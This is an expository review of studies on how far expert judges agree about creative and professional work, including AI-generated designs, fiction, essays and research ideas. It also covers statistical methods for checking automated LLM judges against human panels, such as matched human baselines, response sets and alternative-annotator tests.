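Davis and colleagues (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, found judges who agreed because they shared an error. Auditors estimated how often errors occur in manufacturing, natural resources and banking. For manufacturing, auditors who agreed more were also more accurate. The same was true for natural resources among auditors with more than a year's experience in it, and for banking among those with more than three years. Less experienced auditors seem to have guessed that natural resources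 and banking were like manufacturing, which made their estimates agree with each other but also made them inaccurate.

The researchers could detect the problem because they could compare the estimates with error frequencies. If critics all favour long sentences because their teachers did, their ratings will agree in the same way, but there is no list of correct ratings to check them against. Experts' higher agreement about films or stories is therefore evidence of a shared standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is good.

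If a right answer exists, low agreement between judges limits how accurate they can both be. If two wine judges' ratings correlate at 0.34, they can't both correlate with the right answer at more than 0.82, even if their errors are exact opposites. If their errors are unrelated and they are equally accurate, each correlates with the right answer at 0.58. But if there is no single right answer, these figures can't be used to assess how good either judge is.

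Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who are unlikely to share the same habits. This is why Hume thought it mattered that Homer had pleased people with different religions and languages. The core of agreement among Diederich and colleagues' readers also carries more weight because the readers came from several professions. A rule of thumb from one profession can't easily explain that agreement, although something they all learned at school might.

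## How far do experts agree about work made by AI?

Professionals' agreement about AI output ranges from barely better than chance for research ideas to fairly close for short passages of literary prose. It also varies a lot within each field, depending on what the judges compare and what they are asked.

### Design

Hopkins and colleagues built the Human Creativity Benchmark around the prediction that professionals would agree on criteria anyone can check, such as whether an image follows the brief, and disagree about taste.

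The 28 professionals came from 13 countries and judged AI work in five fields: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Four models competed in each field. The prompts followed three stages of a design project: ideation, in which a designer looks for a direction; mockup, which develops that direction; and refinement, which makes small corrections to a nearly finished design. For each prompt, about five professionals chose between every pair of outputs without knowing which models had made them. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal, and explained their opinions in writing.

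Hopkins and colleagues give Kendall's W at every stage for two of the fields. The last column is a new calculation that converts W to the average correlation between two judges' rankings, assuming five judges and no ties:

| Field | Stage | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 |
| Ad images | Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 |
| Ad images | Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 |
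| Landing pages | Ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Landing pages | Mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Landing pages | Refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 |

Experts agreed about ad images at most as much as the four Australian wine critics did. Their agreement about landing pages fell sharply after ideation and stayed well below Ashton's average for wine judges.

The professionals' comments suggest why the two fields moved in opposite directions. For ad images, typography made up about 34 percent of the mentions in refinement, compared with 3 percent in ideation, and people can agree more easily on whether lettering is readable than on whether a concept is exciting. For landing pages, one model's work stood out in ideation, but by refinement all four models were making pages that worked, so the professionals had fewer faults to point to and increasingly explained their rankings by personal preference.

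This fits the prediction, but other evidence is weaker. Hopkins and colleagues say that agreement was consistently higher for prompt adherence than for visual appeal, but their tables don't report agreement separately for each scale. Ratings for usability and visual appeal also correlated at 0.818 by the refinement stage, so it is doubtful that one measured a professional standard and the other taste.

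The tables do give 60 values of Krippendorff's alpha, one for each model at each stage. They range from −0.134 to 0.770, with a median of 0.14, and 12 are negative. Each value covers a single model's outputs, so it doesn't measure agreement about which model is best. In landing-page ideation, for example, W was 0.484 but the four alphas were all between −0.060 and 0.075. The professionals partly agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 made better pages than its rivals, but they didn't agree on which of Claude's pages were best. The individual alphas are also imprecise, because each is based on only about five judges and six prompts.

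Hopkins and colleagues argue that disagreement in creative work reflects real differences in taste rather than measurement error. Their study had no second round of ratings, so its data can't separate personal taste from occasion noise, which is variation in the same person's ratings from one occasion to another. Ratings of the four models' landing pages didn't differ significantly at the mockup and refinement stages. This could be because the judges had opposite tastes or because they had no firm preferences.

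The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. All five are affiliated with Contra, the network of independent creatives from which they recruited the judges. Contra advertises that it connects creatives with AI teams training models to understand taste, so it benefits if developers believe professional taste is valuable and hard to replace.

The paper's count of about 15,000 judgments seems too high. A professional who judged four outputs made six choices and gave twelve ratings, so there should be twice as many ratings as choices. The published data has this ratio, with 3,174 choices and 6,348 ratings, but the paper reports 5,940 of each, so it may have counted every choice twice.

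### Fiction and essays

Writers with similar training can agree much more closely than these designers did. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The writers and three AI models were given the same instructions and produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

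The writers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which and without ever judging their own work. Three writers judged each pair, as did about 20 college-educated general readers. They chose the better-written passage in one task and the one closer to the author's style in another. Agreement between judges, measured by kappa, was:

| AI passages | Question | Writers | General readers |
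|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Better written | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted only | Closer in style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Closer in style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that, in the same experiment, the writers' majority verdict favored the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs when the AI had only a prompt, but favored the AI passage in 62 percent of pairs after fine-tuning.

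The writers agreed more about quality after fine-tuning, with kappa rising from 0.41 to 0.67, even though fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that made AI prose recognizable. Their choices after fine-tuning split fairly evenly between human and AI, so a kappa of 0.67 means that two writers picked the same passage about 84 percent of the time.

Part of the increase may come from the design. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with three human passages, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages. If one of these was unusually good or bad, the writers could agree about it three times. Kappa may also have been lower before fine-tuning because the human passages won so often.

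The writers often agreed on their reasons as well as their verdicts. Two of them independently criticised a passage in the style of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. General readers more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One general reader complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although they are a known feature of his style.

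This agreement may partly reflect a shared education. The writers were all aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and had studied in similar programmes, so editors or critics of another generation might have chosen differently. Some of the writers also came to doubt their own standards. In interviews with 21 of them after the experiment, one admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about choosing the easier passage over the more original one.

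Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, report a smaller study in which judges agreed on one comparison but not on another. Three undergraduates who were majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays out of 100. School students had written six of the essays, and four AI models had written six each. The readers' average scores were:

| Reader | Students | GPT-4o | Solar | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 |
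|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 50.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 70.0 |
| Reader 2 | 55.3 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Reader 3 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 68.7 |

All three readers scored every AI model at least nine points above the students. But Reader 2 put GPT-4o first while the others preferred Qwen2, and only Reader 1 placed Solar above Llama 3.1. Some of these differences are too small to show a difference in taste. Readers 2 and 3 each scored GPT-4o and Qwen2 only about a point apart, on six essays per model.

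The readers' judgments that the AI essays were better weren't fully independent either. In an earlier round, they had guessed who wrote a different set of essays, learned the answers and discussed which features had revealed the AI's work. They then helped write the scoring rubric, and recorded a guess about the author of each new essay while scoring it. Any shared belief about what AI essays are like could have moved all their scores in the same direction.

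### Research ideas and professional work

Agreement is lowest where judges have to predict how something will turn out. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 79 researchers review proposals for projects about language models. The proposals came from human researchers, from an AI system, or from the same system with a person choosing the best ones. Two to four people reviewed each proposal, spending about half an hour per review and using a form that explained in detail what each score meant.

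To measure agreement, the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then tested how well the other half's scores told the two groups apart. Agreement was 56.1 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. The same measure gives 66.0 percent for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9 percent for papers about language models at the 2024 ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Corrected for chance in a way similar to kappa, the three figures are about 0.12, 0.32 and 0.44.

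The figure is low even though the test leaves out the middling ideas, which should be the hardest to agree on. One likely reason is that the reviewers had no experimental results to look at. They also seem to have relied on the qualities that are hardest to check. Their overall scores correlated at 0.854 with how exciting they found an idea and 0.725 with how novel they found it, but only 0.097 with how feasible. The ideas may also have varied little in quality, since the human researchers said the ones they submitted were about average for them.

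Si and colleagues found that AI ideas scored higher for novelty than human ideas, averaging 5.64 against 4.84, even though reviewers' agreement about individual ideas was low. The difference was statistically significant, based on more than 100 reviews of each group. A single review would still be a poor guide to whether a particular idea is worth pursuing.

Agreement is higher for finished professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with a human expert's work on the same task. The tasks included legal, medical, financial and engineering work, and took an expert seven hours on average. The graders received unlabelled files and spent more than an hour on a typical comparison. They could prefer either one or call a tie.

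Two graders counted as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict, and as half agreeing if one called a tie and the other had a preference. Agreement on this measure averaged 70.8 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct it for chance because they considered coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha less suited to ordered verdicts, although alpha has a version for ordered scales. Two graders who picked verdicts at random, but used each verdict as often as each other, would score at least 50 percent on average. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore at most about 0.42, close to the writers' figure for prompted AI prose.

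Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a human's and less likely to win. The first reason concerns real agreement, but a low win rate also raises the agreement expected by chance, as would a very high one.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how graders weigh different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A grader who cares most about correct calculations could reasonably choose different work from one who cares most about how the slides would look to a client.

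### What makes agreement more likely?

Experts agree more when work has visible defects, because defects give them something specific to point out. Hodgson's wine judges were most consistent about wines they disliked, and the design benchmark shows a similar pattern. Its highest alpha, 0.770, was for brand mockups by Flux 2 Max, which also had the lowest ratings for prompt adherence and usability. The professionals' comments suggest that they treated usability as a minimum requirement. At the refinement stage, outputs with a usability score of 5 finished in the top two 84 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for outputs with a score of 1.

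But judges can also agree about good work. The benchmark's second-highest alpha, 0.590, was for brand ideas by Gemini 3 Image, which had the largest share of wins at that stage. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports that literary experts who rated very short stories by human authors agreed most about two by an expert writer. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment agreed more about quality once the AI no longer had its most obvious faults.

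As with wine and children's stories, experts agree more easily about AI work when the gaps in quality are wide. The Korean readers agreed when comparing students with AI, which were far apart in quality, but not when comparing AI models that were close. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts often had near-zero agreement on exact scores but agreed more on which ideas were stronger, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

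This explanation is hard to test with the judges' own verdicts, because a model can win by a wide margin only if most judges prefer it. A wide margin is therefore partly a result of agreement and can't also explain it. A better test would use works whose quality differs for a reason known in advance, such as designs with and without a deliberate layout error.

Narrow criteria help judges agree when the judges can check them. The Korean rubric gave full marks for spelling and standard usage if errors stayed below 1 percent of the words, and all 72 ratings of AI essays on this criterion were full marks. Natural phrasing was also a narrow criterion, which readers marked as "appropriate" or "inappropriate", but they applied it in opposite ways. One reader found every AI model's phrasing more natural than the students', and another found every model's less natural. The correlation between single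 readers' scores was only 0.091, on a measure that also counts differences in severity as disagreement.

The same limit appears in other work, such as Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists. In the fiction experiment, writers who saw the original author's passage agreed more about style than about general quality when the AI had only a prompt, but less after fine-tuning.

Total scores can show more agreement than the criteria behind them. For the Korean essays, agreement between individual readers was 0.605 on the total score, 0.185 on creative content and 0.158 on creative expression. Some of the higher agreement on totals arises because random errors in the 16 separate scores partly cancel out. But agreement on organisation, which combined only two criteria, was 0.621, slightly higher than on the total, so it also matters which criteria are combined. Spelling and formal style together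 accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap between AI and student essays, and the readers gave nearly every AI essay full marks for both.

A total score can also hide disagreement. If one reader gives an essay 9 for ideas and 5 for language, and another gives it 5 for ideas and 9 for language, both totals are 14, but the two readers would give opposite advice about what the student should work on.

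## When experts disagree, what should an automated judge be tested against?

Researchers often compare how closely an automated judge agrees with a pooled label to how closely people agree with one another. This comparison favors the automated judge, because a pooled label contains less personal taste and occasion noise than one person's ratings.

Wine judging shows how large the effect can be. In Ashton's review, two judges' ratings correlate at 0.34 on average. Suppose an automated judge is exactly as good as one of these people, so its ratings also correlate at 0.34 with each person's. If any two judges correlate at *r*, one judge's correlation with the average of *k* others is:

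correlation with the average = *r*√*k*/√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For an average of four judges, this comes to 0.48. A fifth wine judge would also reach 0.48, so comparing that figure with 0.34 would wrongly suggest that the automated judge had outperformed the experts.

The fair comparison for an automated judge is with that fifth judge. This matched human baseline measures how well one held-out person agrees with the pooled ratings of the rest.

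### The matched human baseline

He and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine the best automated judges from three earlier software engineering studies. Many of the criteria in those studies are matters of opinion, such as whether a summary is concise or code is easy to read.

| Work | Items | People who rated each item | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of computer code | 1,163 | Three of nine annotators | GPT-4-turbo |
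| Commit messages, which describe a change to code | 400 | Six volunteers | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | Nine computer science students | Mistral Large |

The researchers first grouped the items by how closely the raters agreed. A code summary went into the high-agreement group if all three ratings matched, the partial group if two matched, and the low group if all three differed. For commit messages, the groups depended on whether the highest and lowest ratings were equal, one point apart, or further apart. Readability was rated by nine people, who would rarely all give the same rating, so its high group required only five of them to match the median.

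Depending on the criterion, the low-agreement group held 3 to 12 percent of the code summaries but 45 to 50 percent of the commit messages. Readers can't tell from a single agreement figure for a whole dataset whether people disagreed about a few items or half of them.

To calculate the matched baseline, He and colleagues set one person aside, took the median of the others' ratings for each item, and paired it with that person's rating. They repeated this for every person and calculated a single Krippendorff's alpha from all the pairs. The results for readability were:

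| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The nine students with one another | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large with the median of all nine | 0.28 |
| One held-out student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |

The figures give no reason to think Mistral Large is better than a student. The first two seem to show it beating the students, but the third shows that a student does better on the same kind of test. The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant, so the data don't establish that Mistral Large is worse, either.

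A second check avoids pooling. The average alpha was 0.18 between two students and 0.11 between Mistral Large and one student. Again, the difference favours the students but is not statistically significant.

The baseline also explains much of GPT-4's apparent success with the commit messages people disagreed about most. On how well a message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the volunteers' agreement with one another was only 0.40. A held-out volunteer's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over that volunteer was no longer significant. GPT-4 did keep a small but significant lead of 0.07 when it was compared with individual volunteers.

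### Why contested items make a judge look good

An automated judge sometimes still appears to outperform humans after researchers apply the matched baseline. Code summaries were rated partly on content adequacy, or how well the summary covers what the code does. On this criterion, GPT-4-turbo's ratings of contested summaries reached an alpha of 0.45 with the pooled label for Java code and 0.41 for Python code. The matched human baseline was close to zero in both languages, so GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 in each.

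The way researchers select contested items can produce such a lead. Suppose a researcher picks a summary because two people disagree about it, one rating it 2 and the other 4. Selecting for disagreement guarantees a gap between their ratings, which here is two points. Their median is 3, so a third person who gives 2, 3 or 4 will be within one point of it. The third person looks closer to the panel than its members are to each other, without being a better judge of summaries.

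He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the automated judge's place. They held out one of the three human ratings and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. Then they measured how far the held-out human, and GPT-4-turbo, appeared to beat the baseline on those summaries:

| Judge | Lead on Java summaries | Lead on Python summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 0.48 | 0.39 |
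| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The human's lead was even larger than GPT-4-turbo's, so the original result isn't evidence of superhuman judgment. A publisher could make the same mistake if it picked out the stories its editors disagree about most, found that an automated judge matches the editors' average better than they match one another, and concluded that the judge is better than the editors. An editor who took no part in choosing the stories might match the average just as well.

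With six or more raters, researchers can avoid most of this problem by using one group to identify contested items and another to measure agreement. When He and colleagues did this for the commit messages, GPT-4's lead over the matched baseline shrank to 0.03.

### Do newer models do better?

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. This table gives alpha over all the items in each dataset, including those people agreed about:

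| Criterion | Held-out human | Best judge in the earlier study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy (Java) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy (Python) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness (Java) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness (Python) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency (Java) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
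| Fluency (Python) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models did significantly worse than the held-out human in every row. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the older judge in only four of the nine rows, and the other two models did so in two each.

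This doesn't necessarily mean the newer models understand code less well. The researchers reused the earlier studies' instructions, in the configurations that had worked best for the older judges, and these may not suit newer models. Alpha is also sensitive to severity, so a model that ranks summaries much as people do could still score badly if it marks them all more harshly. All three models have successors that the study didn't test.

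Two methods that combine several AI verdicts did well on readability. CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents rate the code separately and then negotiate a score, reached 0.52. SE-Jury, which merges the results of several judging strategies, reached 0.46. Neither differed significantly from the human baseline of 0.40 in the main analysis. But SE-Jury fell to −0.04 on whether a commit message explained the reason for a change, so combining verdicts isn't a dependable solution.

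The people in these studies were mostly students, volunteers or annotators, and the baseline can only show how closely a judge agrees with them. If nine students share a mistaken idea about what makes code readable, a model that correctly disagrees with them, as an experienced engineer would, will score below the baseline. A test of an automated judge of fiction or design therefore needs a panel whose opinions the developer wants the judge to reproduce.

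### Reducing the comparison to one score

Separate results for each group of items are informative but make it hard to rank many judges, so He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). A judge gets 0 if its ratings are no closer to people's than a random scorer's are, and 1 if they are as close to people's ratings as those are to one another. The random scorer ignores the item and gives each score as often as people gave it across the whole dataset.

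For each item, the calculation uses the average distance between two people's ratings, between the judge and a person, and between the random scorer and a person. The item's weight *w* is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if that would be negative. The score is then:

HCA = Σ*w*(random distance − judge's distance)/Σ*w*(random distance − human distance)

He and colleagues give an example with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where people use every score equally often:

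| People's ratings | Human distance | Random distance | Weight | Judge's rating | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | – |

The numerator is 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33), or 2.67. The denominator is 2 × (2 − 0) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.67), or 4.44. HCA is therefore 2.67 / 4.44, or 0.60, so the judge is 60 percent of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

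A judge that gave each item its median rating would have scored 1.05. A judge can therefore score above 1 just by staying near the middle of people's opinions, and He and colleagues warn that such a score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

The weights also limit what HCA can show about creative work. The item rated 1, 3 and 5 has zero weight, so the judge's rating of it doesn't affect the result. A poster that five designers rate 1 and five rate 5 would also have zero weight if designers use every score equally often. This is reasonable for a developer who only cares about clear cases, but one who wants to know how the judge handles divisive work needs a different measure.

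HCA is also unreliable when people barely agree. On code readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.85 and 0.88, which looks nearly human, even though all three were well below the matched baseline in the table above. The students' ratings were only slightly closer to one another than random ratings would have been, so the gap between a score of 0 and a score of 1 was too narrow to distinguish judges well. He and colleagues recommend reporting the width of this gap alongside the score.

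### When one person would accept several answers

The methods so far assume that each person's rating is the only one that person would accept. But a designer who gives a poster a 4 may think a 3 would be just as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters when researchers choose an automated judge.

Most studies ask for a forced choice, in which each person picks one answer. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking instead for a response set, which includes every answer the person considers reasonable. Imagine two panels of ten designers who decide whether an image suits a brand:

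| Panel | Would accept only "yes" | Would accept only "no" | Would accept either | Result of a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Panel B | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 yes, 4 no |

If the undecided designers in Panel B split evenly when forced to choose, the two panels produce identical results. But Panel A is divided, while everyone in Panel B would accept "yes". An automated judge that answers "no" contradicts six members of Panel A but only two of Panel B.

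Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover response sets, the answers each rater would accept, from forced choices unless the options cover every combination of those answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if raters are told to use it when both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations, so it is easier to let raters tick every score they would accept.

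Researchers can then calculate what share of the panel would accept each answer. In Panel B, 100 percent would accept "yes" and 80 percent would accept "no". The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most of the designers accept both. The researchers also collect response sets from the automated judge and can measure the average squared difference between its figures and the panel's.

Forcing a choice can change which judge looks best because people and models may break ties differently. Suppose people and a model both rate 30 of 100 comments as borderline. If people label these comments harmless when forced to choose, and the model labels them toxic, the test will count 30 disagreements. Another model could score better by breaking ties as people do, even if it is worse at identifying borderline comments.

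Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the task of judging whether online comments were toxic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were tested against forced choices. When they were tested against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30 percent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. This was the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced choices in any of the tasks.

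Response sets also let the people using the ratings decide how to handle borderline cases. A children's website might remove a comment if it is toxic on any reasonable reading, while a discussion forum might keep it if it is harmless on any reasonable reading. Forced choices leave that decision to the raters, and nobody knows how they made it.

But response sets don't resolve differences in taste. If one designer would accept only a 5 for a poster and another would accept only a 1, their response sets will differ as much as their single ratings would. The method is useful because it separates people who can't choose between two answers from people who firmly disagree, and only firm disagreement needs to be explained by taste or error.

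### Testing whether a model could replace a person

Agreement scores don't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model could replace a human rater. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

1. The researcher leaves one person out and finds out, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people's ratings.
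2. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because human ratings cost more, and tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result. If it is, the model wins against that person.
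4. After doing this for everyone, and correcting for the number of tests, the researcher counts the wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose three editors rate a story 3, 4 and 5, and the model rates it 4. When the researcher leaves out the editor who gave 3, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5. The model's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.71, while the omitted editor's is 1.58, so the model is closer on this story.

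In a small study, the model may have to do better than the person to pass, even with an allowance for doing slightly worse. For example, with 100 stories, 15 of them tied, and an allowance of 10 percentage points, the model would have to be strictly closer on about 46 stories, against 39 for the editor, to win at the usual 5 percent significance level, even before the correction for multiple tests. Passing is therefore fairly strong evidence, but a model may fail only because the study was too small.

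Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompting method passed on nine of them. This count is generous, because up to 24 combinations could pass on each dataset. They also propose ranking models by the average probability that the model is at least as close to the group as a randomly chosen person is.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version from the same group, is for datasets in which different people rate different items. It replaces one human rating of each item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10 percent. The group tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and found that success depended mainly on the task. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset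 with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

Both tests favour a judge close to the centre of opinion. Suppose three editors rate a story 1, 3 and 5, and a model gives it 3. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, the model beats the editors who gave 1 and 5, and ties with the one who gave 3. This suits a magazine that wants to know what its editors generally think, but not one that wants to know whether some of them would love the story.

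Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't sufficient when the aim is to represent different perspectives, because a model can pass without matching a smaller group of raters. For that purpose, they suggest running the test separately within each group.

They also recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2, since otherwise there may be no shared opinion for the model to preserve. Most alphas for single models in Hopkins and colleagues' design benchmark were below 0.2. Agreement across all the models could be higher, but a developer would need to check this before using the test.

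### Is agreement among automated judges evidence?

An automated judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. Their verdicts flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average. The flip rate was above 20 percent for 28 percent of the questions and reached 56 percent for one. Settings that remove most of the randomness from a model's output reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them.

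Repeated runs can correct random flips but not a stable bias. If a model gives its less common verdict on one run in five, the majority of five independent runs will give that verdict only about 6 percent of the time. But GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 72 percent of the questions, and more runs with the answers in the same order would not remove this bias. Yagubyan also found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

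Asking several different models may not solve this, because the models may share a bias. Their agreement would then be little evidence that they are right, as with the inexperienced auditors who agreed because they had made the same wrong assumption.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, found signs of this in verdicts on literature reviews, which summarise existing research on a topic. They recruited 105 people who had experience of writing AI papers and asked them to compare anonymous drafts by humans and AI systems, on topics they knew. The researchers then had the model Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons, and measured how often a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with it:

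| Criterion | Two experts | Two models | Qwen3 and an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

The models agreed with each other much more than Qwen3 agreed with the experts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models share preferences, perhaps for fluent prose and tidy formatting.

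The case is strongest for overall usefulness, where experts agreed 86 percent of the time and Qwen3 matched them only 61 percent. It is weak for research suggestions and support for claims, where the experts agreed so little that Qwen3 matched them about as well as another expert did. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because the experts could call a tie or reject both drafts, while Qwen3's instructions required it to choose one. With fewer possible answers, two models are more likely to match by chance.

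Experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness, ahead of nine AI systems, while Qwen3 ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 between the two rankings, but recalculating it from their published ratings gives 0.64. Leaving out the human drafts raises the recalculated figure to 0.97.

Qwen3 ranked the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, and went badly wrong only when comparing them with human writers. Both differences between its ranking of the AI systems and the experts' put a Qwen system one place higher. That is too little to prove that Qwen3 favours its own family, but the possibility is worth checking. A developer who tested this judge only on AI drafts would think it excellent, and might trust it to decide whether AI had overtaken human writers.

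When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3 similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research gaps taken from the human drafts, the correlation rose from 0.467 to 0.792. They warn that such a judge could reinforce established academic styles and discourage unusual but valuable work.

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, found a similar pattern with images. Three people and three AI models judged which image in each of 60 pairs expressed a cultural value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. For example, one image might show a teacher and students on more equal terms than the other. A model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the images.

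| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 54% | 0.30 |
| Two models | 74% | 0.55 |
| Majority of models with majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

Most of the gap came from ties. A majority of people called each of 30 pairs about the same, but a majority of models did so for only five pairs. In the other 30 pairs, where people preferred one image, the models chose the same image 22 times. The models therefore often agreed with people's preferences, but they also reported differences where people saw none. Forcing everyone to choose an image would have hidden this disagreement over ties and made the models' judgments look closer to people's than they were.

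In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items. Across all tasks, each group's average scores were highly reliable, but the two groups agreed less with each other than their reliability might suggest. Agreement between the models dropped sharply when they rated the quality of open-ended writing. Agreement between people and models was highest on a 0 to 5 scale and lowest on a 0 to 10 scale, so a figure from one scale may not apply to another.

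Shared errors do the most damage when developers use one model to decide which test items are good enough to test others. Tang and Qu (2026) studied this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to sound more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs, at most half the people had chosen the intended sentence. A useful checker should flag the labels on those 19 pairs as doubtful.

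When three models had to choose a sentence from each pair, they agreed with the majority of people on 94 to 95 percent of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they identified only 9 to 20 percent of the doubtful labels, while a single person identified 47 percent. Nearly all the labels were sound, so a checker could score well on agreement by accepting almost every label.

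The models' false alarms also followed a pattern. Tang and Qu had a model rate the English sentences and a larger French set, then tested ten other language models on the same pairs. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the first model had flagged than on those it had accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect. These tests concern grammar, but a developer who lets a model discard doubtful ratings of stories or designs also risks removing the cases where people and models differ.

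## Can an automated judge predict who will disagree?

An automated judge can match the pooled label on every poster and still fail to predict which posters designers will disagree about. Disagreement can be predicted at the level of the group or the individual. A group prediction estimates the judgment distribution, for example that 60 percent of designers will give a poster a 5 and 40 percent will give it a 1. An individual prediction estimates how a specific designer will judge the poster.

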